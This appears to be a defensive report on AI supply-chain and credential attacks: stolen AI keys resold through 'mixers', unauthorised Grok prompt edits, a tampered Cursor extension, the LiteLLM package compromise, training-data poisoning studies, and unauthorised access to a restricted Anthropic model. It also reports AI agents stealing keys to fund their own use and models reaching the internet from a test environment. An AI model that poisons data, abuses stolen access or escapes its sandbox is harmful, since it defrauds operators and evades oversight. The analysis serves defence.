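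The companies give different causes for the breaches. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI blame stolen or misused credentials, Warp suspects a supplier, OpenCode blames an old system, and Railway blames a flaw in the machines that build its customers' programs. Read and McCarthy found no single flaw or supplier that links the attacks. In all the public reports, the attackers targeted stored environment variables, above all the keys to AI models. Fireworks, OpenCode and Warp also reported signs that swarms of AI agents had carried out the attacks.

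That is weak evidence of a single campaign, because separate groups would choose the same target if stolen AI keys were easy to sell. The count may also be higher because attention to the early cases led other companies to look harder and disclose more. Northflank, for example, acted after Wiz alerted it on 30 October. It told customers to assume that the intruders had every environment variable those customers had stored. Zeabur has decided to shut down because of its breach.

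Railway has published one of the more detailed accounts. On 20 October an intruder used a previously unknown flaw to read files on a machine that built customers' programs, and found a credential there. The credential was meant for a few routine tasks, such as publishing finished builds, but an internal workflow system also accepted it. Through that system, the intruder reached a copy of Railway's source code and found a configuration mistake in it that led to a machine that could decrypt customers' variables. iTnews reports that the intruder decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, and took linked-account tokens for 1,852 users, including OAuth tokens for GitHub.

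The flaw gave the intruder access to only one machine, but excess permissions in Railway's own systems let the intruder go further. If the workflow system had rejected a credential intended for publishing builds, the intruder would have needed another way forward. Railway expelled the intruder on 21 October after an effort that TechRadar says lasted 26 hours. The company believes the intruder was using AI models with their safety restrictions removed, but it has not published its evidence.

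Database logs showed that the intruder searched for variables whose names matched AI providers' keys, and favoured customers who had stored many variables. Thieves then ran up an estimated $740,000 of AI use. Over 100,000 workspaces, that averages $7.40 per workspace, but the loss was surely very uneven, since many workspaces may have held no AI key.

Providers differ on refunds. Amazon and Google have begun issuing them, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business are reviewing individual claims, and Anthropic was still in discussions when Railway published its report. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, is enforcing its no-refund policy. Railway has promised to cover whatever the providers do not, but customers of a smaller platform could hardly count on that, particularly if the platform is closing.

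### What happened to two stolen keys

Wiz tracked two companies' keys after thieves took them from one of the breached platforms, which Wiz does not name. Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody tested both keys from a home internet connection, in a one-minute sweep that also tried keys from other organisations. The tester tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, and then Claude Opus 5.5, which worked.

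For several days afterwards, a small program made 14 to 120 calls a day with the keys, apparently to check that they still worked. The calls on the two keys came about a minute apart, so one operation was probably checking both. Heavy use began later. The figures for the first key come from Read and McCarthy, and those for the second come from Infobae.

| | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| First test | Within 30 minutes | Within 30 minutes |
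| Heavy use began | After 4 days | After 7 days |
| Heavy use lasted | 30 hours | 13 hours |
| Calls made | About 800,000 | About 1.7 million |
| Calls that succeeded | About 90% | More than 1 million, or roughly 60% |

Wiz estimates that usage on the two keys came to more than $100,000 at list prices. Almost all of that came at the end, so a company that replaced its key within three days of the theft would have avoided nearly all of it. But it would have needed a prompt warning from the platform, because the quiet checks were hard to notice. If a key normally handles 10,000 calls a day, even 120 extra calls add only 1.2%.

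The first company's settings also made the heavy use easier than necessary by letting Amazon's AI service, Bedrock, spread calls across regions of the world. The thief routed every call that way, so Amazon's limits on request rates blocked only about 6% of them. The second key had restrictions, which may be why more of its calls failed, but over a million still got through.

### The market for stolen AI access

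Thieves take AI keys mostly to sell the access, since a key can produce more answers than one person could use. The security company Sysdig named the practice LLMjacking in May 2024, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover 'LLMjacking' Scheme Targeting Cloud-Hosted AI Models* (2024). Intruders had stolen Amazon cloud credentials and used them to reach Claude models. They also had software that could relay a buyer's requests without revealing the credentials, so one theft could serve many buyers. Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day.

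Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November with its incident-response firm Mandiant, describes a more organised trade. Some groups break into companies and steal access, while others run "LLM Mixers", Google's name for services that pool stolen access and sell it to subscribers. One mixer, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models. A comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that Google believes Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys.

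One thief who supplied Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. Jet Night would have had to sell almost 17,000 monthly subscriptions to pay that bill itself, which supports Google's reasoning. Its customers put up with occasional outages, which probably happen when a victim notices the theft and revokes a key.

Jet Night's victim paid about $2 a call on average, while the successful calls on Wiz's two keys cost roughly six cents each. Long prompts, long answers and expensive models all raise the price of a call, so a company that monitors only the number of calls could miss the costliest thefts.

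Mandiant handled several LLMjacking cases in 2026, at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. In some cases, charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and the largest totals reached $1 million before the victim cut off access. These cases were serious enough for the companies to call in investigators, so typical losses are probably much smaller. After the breach of OpenCode, whose console stores developers' keys for several AI providers, users reported charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026).

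A company can receive such a bill even if it doesn't use AI. In several of Mandiant's cases, intruders turned on cloud AI services that were switched off in the victim's account. A group that Google labels UNC6993 tried to create extra keys and enable more services in its victims' accounts, and quickly ran up over $100,000 in charges (TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*). The security company CrowdStrike investigated a May 2026 case in which nearly 200,000 requests went through a stolen account in two minutes. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that many seemed to come from a reseller's customers, so the buyers were evidently waiting before the thief got access.

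Some buyers just want cheap AI. Others may want the keys for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers and takes a great many calls. OpenCode and CommandCode blamed distillation for their breaches, and Railway suspects it, though nobody has publicly traced the stolen access to a particular AI developer. Criminals also use the keys for further attacks. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool sold on a criminal forum, where the buyer supplies the tool with stolen keys and a list of targets. If somebody used the insurer's key this way, the insurer would pay for the attacks, and the provider's logs would show them under the insurer's name.

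Amazon found that, for about a month from 3 October, AI agents searched for poorly protected AI applications, stole their API keys, checked that the keys worked and added them to a pool that paid for the agents' own use of AI. Amazon learned this because the agents also contacted decoy systems, and their requests contained records of their activity. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* notes that the records named hundreds of targets, though the agents may not have breached all of them. When stolen keys pay for the search for more keys, thieves can afford to target small companies that would not be worth a human's time.

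Evaluators make good targets because heavy, irregular use is normal for them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had an API key stolen in March after a researcher left a test application exposed to the internet. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* reports that the thief used $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to alert anyone, and METR could not cap spending on its keys at the time. The stolen key worked only for models that were already public.

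### From Drift into Salesforce

Selling individual API calls is harder with OAuth tokens than with AI keys, but OAuth tokens can give access to a company's records. In 2025, attackers stole Salesforce tokens from Drift, Salesloft's chat application. Drift needed the tokens to look up the people it was chatting with and save the results.

Salesloft says an intruder was in its GitHub account, where it kept its code, between March and June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. Over about ten days in August, the intruder used the tokens to copy data from one Salesforce account after another. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August.

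Google's investigators found that the intruder searched the copied records for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and passwords. Sales and support records contain these because customers paste them into messages when they ask for help. The theft from Drift therefore put at risk people who had never used Drift but had written to a company that did. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its own API tokens in the data taken from its support cases and replaced them all, although it had seen no sign of misuse.

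### From Context.ai to Vercel

In April 2026, a similar attack reached Vercel, a hosting platform for websites and applications, through an AI vendor. The vendor, Context.ai, is a small company that makes AI office software. It confirmed that somebody had entered its Amazon cloud environment in March and had probably taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its consumer users. The attacker used one of those tokens to access Vercel's Google Workspace, which holds the company's email and documents, according to the statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over one employee's Google account, used it to get into that employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems and decrypted some customers' environment variables.

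Context.ai says Vercel was not its customer, so a review of every supplier Vercel paid could have missed Context.ai. One Vercel employee used the tool, and the stolen token from that use was enough to give the attacker access. The list of applications that employees had connected to their Google accounts, which an administrator can inspect, would have been more useful here than Vercel's list of vendors. Vercel thinks the same theft may have affected hundreds of Context.ai's users at many organisations.

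Vercel encrypts all customers' variables in storage, and customers could also mark a variable as "sensitive" so that nobody could read its value back. The attacker got the unmarked variables, which could be turned back into plain text. Developers who had left a key unmarked had to replace it. Vercel has since worked on stronger defaults, which should help more than advice because few people revisit a setting that causes no trouble.

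Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers, then found a few more when it widened its review. It also found accounts with signs of compromise that apparently had nothing to do with the April attack or Vercel's systems. A key can be stolen from any supplier that holds a copy, so a customer who discovers misuse may not know which supplier it was stolen from.

Vercel also publishes software packages that developers build into their own products. An attacker who could alter those packages would have reached far more people than one who could only read keys. Vercel checked the packages with help from GitHub, Microsoft and others, and found no evidence of tampering.

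## Changing an AI system through its tools

Vercel had good reason to check its packages. Someone who alters the insurer's claims assistant can influence every answer it gives from then on, whereas a thief who copies the insurer's stored conversations gets only what policyholders have already typed. The altered assistant may otherwise keep working normally, so the insurer could take a long time to notice.

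### The parts that somebody can change

Different people control different parts of the assistant, and some of them work for suppliers. The table gives typical arrangements.

| Part | Who can normally change it | How visible a change is |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's engineers, and any gateway or platform that stores it | Users rarely see the text, but may notice odd answers |
| Model routing | Whoever runs the gateway, or the inference provider | Low, since answers may only get slightly worse |
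| Safety filters | The model developer, the operator, sometimes the cloud host | Low until a harmful request gets through |
| Software packages | The package's maintainers | The version number changes, but few users read the code |
| Extensions | The publisher and the marketplace that distributes them | Low, because many install updates automatically |
| Training data | The developer's staff, data contractors, authors of web pages the developer collects | Very low, and any effect may appear months later |
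| Model weights | The developer, and any provider or host with a copy | A changed file is easy to detect, but its effect is hard to predict |

A change to the system prompt takes effect with the next question, without retraining the model or rebuilding the software. Many companies store the prompt as a setting rather than as code, so an edit may bypass code review. Poisoned training data has no effect until the developer trains and releases a new model, but its effect is then spread through the weights, and nobody can delete it like a line of text.

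Changes to routing are easy to hide. If a gateway administrator sent a tenth of the insurer's questions to a model that someone else controlled, most answers would probably look the same. The evidence would be in the gateway's records, which the administrator might be able to edit.

Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can check them with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one number in the file changes the hash. The insurer can't run this check if it rents the model through an API, because it never has the file.

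### The unauthorised changes to Grok

The best-known case of an insider changing a system prompt involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users asked Grok to show its instructions and found one telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said an employee had made the change thinking it would help, and that xAI reversed it when users pointed it out. Users could find the instruction only because xAI did not try to keep the prompt secret.

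The next change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. According to the xAI statement quoted by VentureBeat, somebody altered the prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that, as a result, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users had asked about something else.

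xAI said the change broke its internal policies and that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". It did not explain how, name the person responsible or disclose what happened to the staff involved. The missing explanation matters because the possible causes need different fixes. If an employee could publish a prompt without going through review, xAI needed to close that route. If a reviewer approved the edit without reading it, the route was fine and the reviewing was poor. An administrator might also have used emergency powers to skip the review, in which case xAI needed to restrict those powers or at least have somebody check each use of them.

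xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on each change. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It would also have staff watching around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems missed.

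Publishing the prompts lets outsiders see what xAI has approved, but they can't confirm that Grok is using the published text. If an insider changed only the live version, the public copy would still look correct. xAI could catch this by having a program regularly compare the hash of the live prompt with that of the approved one, as long as the people who can edit the prompt can't also edit the program.

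A history of the live prompt would also help explain strange answers. In the same week as the change of 14 May, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had not clarified whether the change caused this.

Requiring approval for every change does little if the approvers can't foresee how a new instruction will affect the model's behaviour, so a company also needs to test the altered system before release. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages. xAI blamed an update to code that ran before questions reached the model. It said the update was live for 16 hours, and did not describe it as unauthorised.

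Both unauthorised changes were clumsy, which helped users find them. But if somebody used the prompt to make the insurer's assistant describe one kind of claim as unlikely to succeed, each answer would sound like ordinary caution, and a policyholder who gave up on a valid claim would have no reason to suspect the prompt.

### A tampered extension in Cursor's marketplace

An outsider can get the same power to alter a system by collecting one credential after another. Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, runs a marketplace for extensions, add-ons that run inside a programmer's editor. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace distributed altered copies of the extension for Anthropic's Claude Code. Cursor published its explanation on 13 November.

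The intruder started with a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, the inference provider breached that month. The key gave read-only access to a cloud storage area that the two companies shared. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Cursor victime d’une cyberattaque*, points out that the intruder could therefore copy the files but not change them.

The files were records of sessions with Cursor's coding agents, mostly from 2025, and Cursor used them to train models. They came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, a setting that keeps a user's data out of training. Some records still contained API keys and other credentials, which the intruder used to get into several of Cursor's accounts with online services. Cursor's own staff presumably use Cursor, which would explain how credentials for its internal tools ended up in the records.

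Those services held archived code, emails with customers, usage statistics, and passwords or keys that customers had sent to the support team. The intruder also found a credential for the marketplace's cache, which stores copies so that the marketplace doesn't have to fetch the original each time. The intruder put the altered extension in the cache. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, notes that the altered extension had the same identifier as Anthropic's real one, so it would have looked to a developer like a normal update.

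The weakness was in the contents of the files that the Fireworks key could read. The permission itself would have looked sensible to a reviewer, since it let a supplier read only the data it needed. Anyone who judges a supplier's access therefore has to consider what a thief could do with the readable data, and should search old logs and transcripts for credentials before sharing them. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* also advises users not to paste passwords or keys into AI coding sessions or support tickets.

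Cursor reports that the theft exposed API credentials for fewer than 0.01% of its customers, and session records for fewer than 0.05% of the users outside Privacy Mode. These shares are a poor measure of how dangerous the theft was, because a single credential was enough to reach the cache.

The marketplace served the altered versions from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, a little over 11 hours. Cursor says up to 5,000 users may have received them. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026), this figure counts possible deliveries, not confirmed infections. Cursor has not disclosed how many computers ran the code.

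The extension gathered details such as the computer's name and user, and tried to set up lasting remote access for the attacker. Reuters' *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* (2026) reports that a key step needed administrator rights, so it would have failed on most machines. Mistakes in the malicious code also hindered the attack. A more careful attacker could have worked without administrator rights, because an extension can already read much of what its user can. If an engineer who maintains the insurer's claims assistant had installed a working version, the attacker could have used her access to change the assistant's code and prompt.

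Cursor removed the files, shut down the marketplace and rebuilt it, replaced the exposed credentials and stopped using Fireworks to run models. Radar Digital's *Cursor reveals origin of the attack on the Claude Code extension* (2026) adds that Cursor identified and blocked the attacker's last activity on 1 November, three days after it removed the extension. Users had to do some of the cleanup themselves because uninstalling the extension could leave the attacker's remote-access settings on the computer.

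The attack did not affect Anthropic's own systems or Open VSX, the public catalogue that supplies Cursor's marketplace with extensions. Microsoft confirmed that its separate marketplace never carried the altered files. Anthropic therefore could not have found the problem by checking its own releases, even though the extension carried Anthropic's name.

### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM, the gateway software that stores keys for many model providers, started with Trivy, a program that scans code for security flaws. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy as one step in the automated system that tested, packaged and released each version. Attackers had compromised Trivy, so the scan gave their code access to everything else in that step's environment.

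Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three decisions for the attack on LiteLLM, which they run. LiteLLM had not pinned the Trivy scanner to a known version, so its release system fetched a compromised one. All the release steps shared one environment, which let the scanner see publishing secrets it did not need. The publishing credentials were long-lived, so they still worked after the thieves copied them.

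On 24 March 2026, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages. They did not need to alter LiteLLM's source code, so a developer who read the public code would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the malicious versions searched each computer they ran on for cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, then sent them to a site whose address resembled LiteLLM's.

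The public timeline suggests that PyPI took longer to withdraw the packages than LiteLLM's estimate of about 40 minutes. The first malicious version appeared at 10:39 UTC. The security company Integrity360 dates the discovery to 11:48, when researchers at FutureSearch, an AI research company, investigated a computer that the malware had accidentally crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says the company was the first to report the problem to PyPI. If both accounts are right, the packages were available for more than an hour. Despite its shorter estimate, LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package before 16:00 to check whether they received a malicious version.

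Even 40 minutes was a long time for such a popular package. TechInformed cites nearly 95 million downloads a month, an average of about 88,000 every 40 minutes. Far fewer organisations than that will have received the malware, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly and many projects ask for one fixed version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the gateway, used fixed versions, so customers who ran it were safe.

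The attackers also tried to slow the response. They used the maintainers' accounts to close the public warning on GitHub and had bots bury it in junk messages. Users often check a project's own page to find out whether a warning is real, so the maintainers' accounts were still useful to the attackers after they had published the packages.

### What happened at Mercor

Mercor installed a malicious version of LiteLLM. The company recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers, and Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security incidents, describes Mercor as the first organisation to confirm publicly that the LiteLLM attack had led to a breach. Mercor said it was one of thousands affected, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain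 attack*.

The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about four terabytes from Mercor, including 939 gigabytes of source code. It published a sample that appeared to contain workplace messages and support tickets. Investigators attribute the LiteLLM attack to a different group, TeamPCP. SC Media's *AI startup Mercor confirms security incident linked to LiteLLM supply chain attack* says it is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. TeamPCP may have sold or shared stolen credentials, but nobody has established that publicly.

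According to unconfirmed reports, the theft exposed some customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor. A developer's training tasks can reveal which skills it is trying to improve, so a rival could learn from them without seeing a model.

Mercor (2026) reported on 25 June that the breach affected sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts, and no employee data. It said the effect on customers was also very limited, because many of them have the experts work on the customer's own platform, and that all the leading AI developers had since increased their work with it. Mercor hired outside investigators but wrote the summary itself, and it did not give the number of people affected, which would be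 nearly 50,000 if it were one per cent of its experts.

Mercor has not reported that anyone altered training data. Having experts work on the customer's platform leaves less to steal at Mercor, but it does not prevent poisoning, because an expert who enters examples directly into a developer's system can shape the model just as much as one who enters them through Mercor's.

### How many poisoned examples a model needs

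A person who poisons training data usually wants to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to describe the attack by the share of the data the attacker controls. That was reassuring, because an attacker who needed a fixed share of a huge dataset would have to control a huge number of documents.

Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption in October 2025. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. If the attack worked, the model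 would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every size. The largest model had trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The 250 documents came to roughly 420,000 tokens, so the poisoned share for the largest model was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

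If an attacker had needed 0.1% of the data, the largest model would have required about 155,000 such documents.

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour that mostly makes the model useless. The study leaves open whether a few hundred documents could teach something more harmful, such as inserting subtle flaws into code. The largest model it tested is also small by current standards. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors in some of its experiments, and commercial models go through a great deal of further training.

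*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether poisoned pre-training data still affects a model after it has been trained to be a helpful and harmless assistant. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the data, and three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the later training. The attack that failed was meant to make the model obey harmful requests, which is probably what worries developers most.

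Data contractors mostly contribute to fine-tuning, which uses far fewer examples than pretraining. Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

For an outsider, the hardest part may be getting documents into the training data, but a contractor's employee is paid to do that. An employee who writes ten examples a day could produce 250 in five working weeks. A group of colleagues, like the one alleged at Coinbase's outsourcer, could write that many within days.

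The developer can still catch the insider by checking a sample of the examples. Suppose reviewers read a random 1% and recognise every poisoned example they see, as they might if the poisoned text is gibberish. The chance that they miss all 250 is 0.99^250, or about 8%. If the poisoned examples look normal and reviewers recognise only one in ten of those they read, the chance of missing them all rises to about 78%.

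One experiment suggests that training examples can look normal and still make a model harmful. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner's music. A model fine-tuned on them took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects. Each example was harmless and could have described many other people, so a reviewer who read them one at a time would have had no reason to reject any, though one who read them together might have seen the pattern. The experiment does not show that the effect would survive a developer's own safety training and testing.

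There is no confirmed public case of a contractor's employee putting a backdoor into a commercial model this way, but that is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a good backdoor would stay hidden until somebody used the trigger. The closest known case involved an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance said it had dismissed the intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It said the sabotage had not affected its commercial models and that reports of enormous losses were exaggerated.

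### What signatures and build records can prove

Software publishers can already use code signing to show that nobody has tampered with a file. The publisher calculates the file's hash and signs it with a secret key. The user's computer calculates the hash again and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the file since the publisher signed it, the check fails.

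Such a check could have stopped the altered Claude Code extension. If Cursor had accepted only files signed with Anthropic's or Open VSX's key, the intruder would have gained very little by controlling the cache. The check would not have helped if the marketplace signed whatever was in its cache, because it would have signed the altered files too.

A signature proves who released a file, but not that the release was authorised. The attackers' code could read the environment that held LiteLLM's publishing credentials. If a signing key had been there too, the attackers could have signed the malicious versions. Signing Grok's prompts would have helped even less if the employee who changed them had the authority to publish, since the signature would have been valid. Preventing that requires someone else to approve changes before release.

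Users also need a trustworthy copy of the public key. LiteLLM now signs its Docker images and keeps the public key in its GitHub repository. An intruder who took over the repository might replace the key, so LiteLLM recommends fetching it from one specific past version, which nobody can alter without changing that version's identifier. The March attack came through PyPI, which these signatures don't cover. LiteLLM planned to replace its permanent PyPI credential with short-lived ones issued for each release. A stolen credential would soon be useless, but malicious code running in the publishing step could still use one before it expires. LiteLLM's plan to run scans and publishing in separate environments addresses that problem.

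Build provenance is a signed record of the source code, build system and instructions used to produce a file. The malicious LiteLLM packages came from outside the official release system, so they could not have had a genuine record from it. Software that required one would have rejected them. But provenance protects only users whose software checks it, and most people install packages from the index without checking.

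A provenance record is also only as trustworthy as the system that produces it. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds, disclosed in December 2020, intruders inserted malicious code while the company's machines were building its product. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to thousands of customers. A provenance record would have listed the correct source code and build system, even though the finished product contained malicious code.

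Reproducible builds address this by having several parties build the program from the same source code on their own machines and compare the results, which should match exactly. A mismatch would have exposed the tampering at SolarWinds. The method takes some effort because small details, such as the time of the build, can change the output. After its attack, LiteLLM did a similar check, comparing its earlier releases with the public source code, and found that they matched.

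None of this helps if the source code is malicious. In 2024, a programmer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years making useful contributions and become one of the project's maintainers, with the right to publish releases. Jia Tan hid part of the malicious code in the public repository and added the rest only to the release files, so comparing the two could have exposed the added part. The signatures were genuine because a real maintainer had made them.

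AI models are harder to check by rebuilding them. Retraining a large model costs about as much as training it the first time, and small differences in how the hardware does arithmetic usually produce different weights. Outsiders therefore can't retrain a model to confirm that its developer used only the approved data. A signature on the weights shows that nobody has changed them since the developer signed them, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor that poisoned data introduced before then.

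A developer can at least record who wrote each training example and when. The record won't show which examples are poisoned, but if the developer later catches an insider, it can find everything else that person wrote, test the model for related behaviour and leave those examples out of the next training run.

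## Restricted models reached through contractors and partners

People who write or grade training examples often need to use the model they are helping to train, sometimes before its release. Other outsiders test models for dangerous abilities, look for security flaws, or get early access as selected customers. Their accounts may give them access to a model that the public can't use or a version without the usual safety filters.

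### Accounts outside the developer's main controls

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, roughly 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors used Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms, where people rate a model's answers or converse with it. Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on any of their exchanges, which numbered about 133 million, because a setting meant only for internal use had switched off the filters and the logging of flagged conversations. Anthropic concluded that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

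Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, which marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is reassuring, though the search would have missed any misuse the model did not recognise.

Testers have good reason to want fewer filters, because a filter that blocks a dangerous answer also hides whether the model could have given it. They often run the model in their own environment, so the developer depends on how they configure it. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had reached the internet from a contractor's test environment and broken into the real systems of three organisations. The contractor was Irregular, which specialises in cybersecurity tests of AI.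 The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed.

Somebody had left internet access open by mistake, not because of deception or bribery. But the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar. A dishonest tester might have gone unnoticed for as long. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its security drive that spring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

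Security researchers and selected customers get early access to a restricted model so that they can fix flaws before attackers have equally capable models. A large customer usually decides which of its own employees use the model, so the developer may not know who at the company is using it.

### How a private group reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided against a general release because the model was so much more capable than its predecessors. In testing, it had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and had written working attacks. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and about 40 other organisations under Project Glasswing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos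 AI model*.

A handful of people in a private online forum got access the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They belonged to a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased models. According to a longer extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, one member had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use models and software for that work. The Mercor breach had revealed the format Anthropic used for the online locations of other models, and the group then used it to guess where Mythos was.

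The group kept using Mythos, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg's source said members gave the model harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection. The source also claimed the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had access to Mythos, but the account of the group's methods and motives depends on one anonymous person who had reason to make the group look harmless.

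When Bloomberg published the story on 21 April, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems.

### Whether anyone stole the contractor's credentials

Later accounts differ on the contractor's role. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* refers to "compromised contractor credentials", which suggests theft. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used the credentials of one of its own members, which fits Bloomberg's account and would make the contractor an insider.

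In both versions, the decisive failure came after sign-in, when the service determined which models the account could use. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, an executive at the security company RunSafe said the group reportedly only had to change a model name. If so, Anthropic's service treated permission to use one model as permission to use another. Developers give models predictable names because customers' programs have to find them, so the names can't be relied on to keep unauthorized users out. A service that checked every request against a list of the models assigned to that account would have refused the group even after a correct guess.

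David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Even if each of 3,000 people with access had only a one in 1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance that at least one would do so is about 95%. But the group that gained access apparently came in through an evaluation contractor, not a Glasswing partner, so having fewer partners might not have kept it out.

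Anthropic's August report describes a closely matching incident. The Next Web reports that Anthropic received an outside tip in April. The company investigated and found that a handful of people working for its data-labelling suppliers had obtained an API key through a flaw and used it to reach models they had not been assigned. One was Mythos Preview, without its filters on biological weapons. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos for about two of them. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. The contractors did not take model weights or reach customer data or the core networks.

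The month and the two-week interval fit the Discord case, since Bloomberg published exactly two weeks after the launch. Other details fit less well, because Bloomberg describes one contractor who evaluated models and a lucky guess, whereas Anthropic describes several contractors in data labelling and a flaw that yielded a key. Both accounts could still describe parts of the same event, but Anthropic has not publicly connected them. If the events were separate, two groups of outsiders reached Anthropic's most restricted model within weeks of its launch. Nobody has publicly named the vendor or confirmed the claim about other unreleased models.

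### Cathedral's entry through business software

In October 2026, Cathedral, a start-up that does offensive and defensive cyber work for the US government, got into Anthropic without using a contractor's account. It reported its results through Anthropic's bug bounty programme. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's human researchers tried for a few days and failed, then its AI agents took less than 12 hours to get in through flaws in third-party business software.

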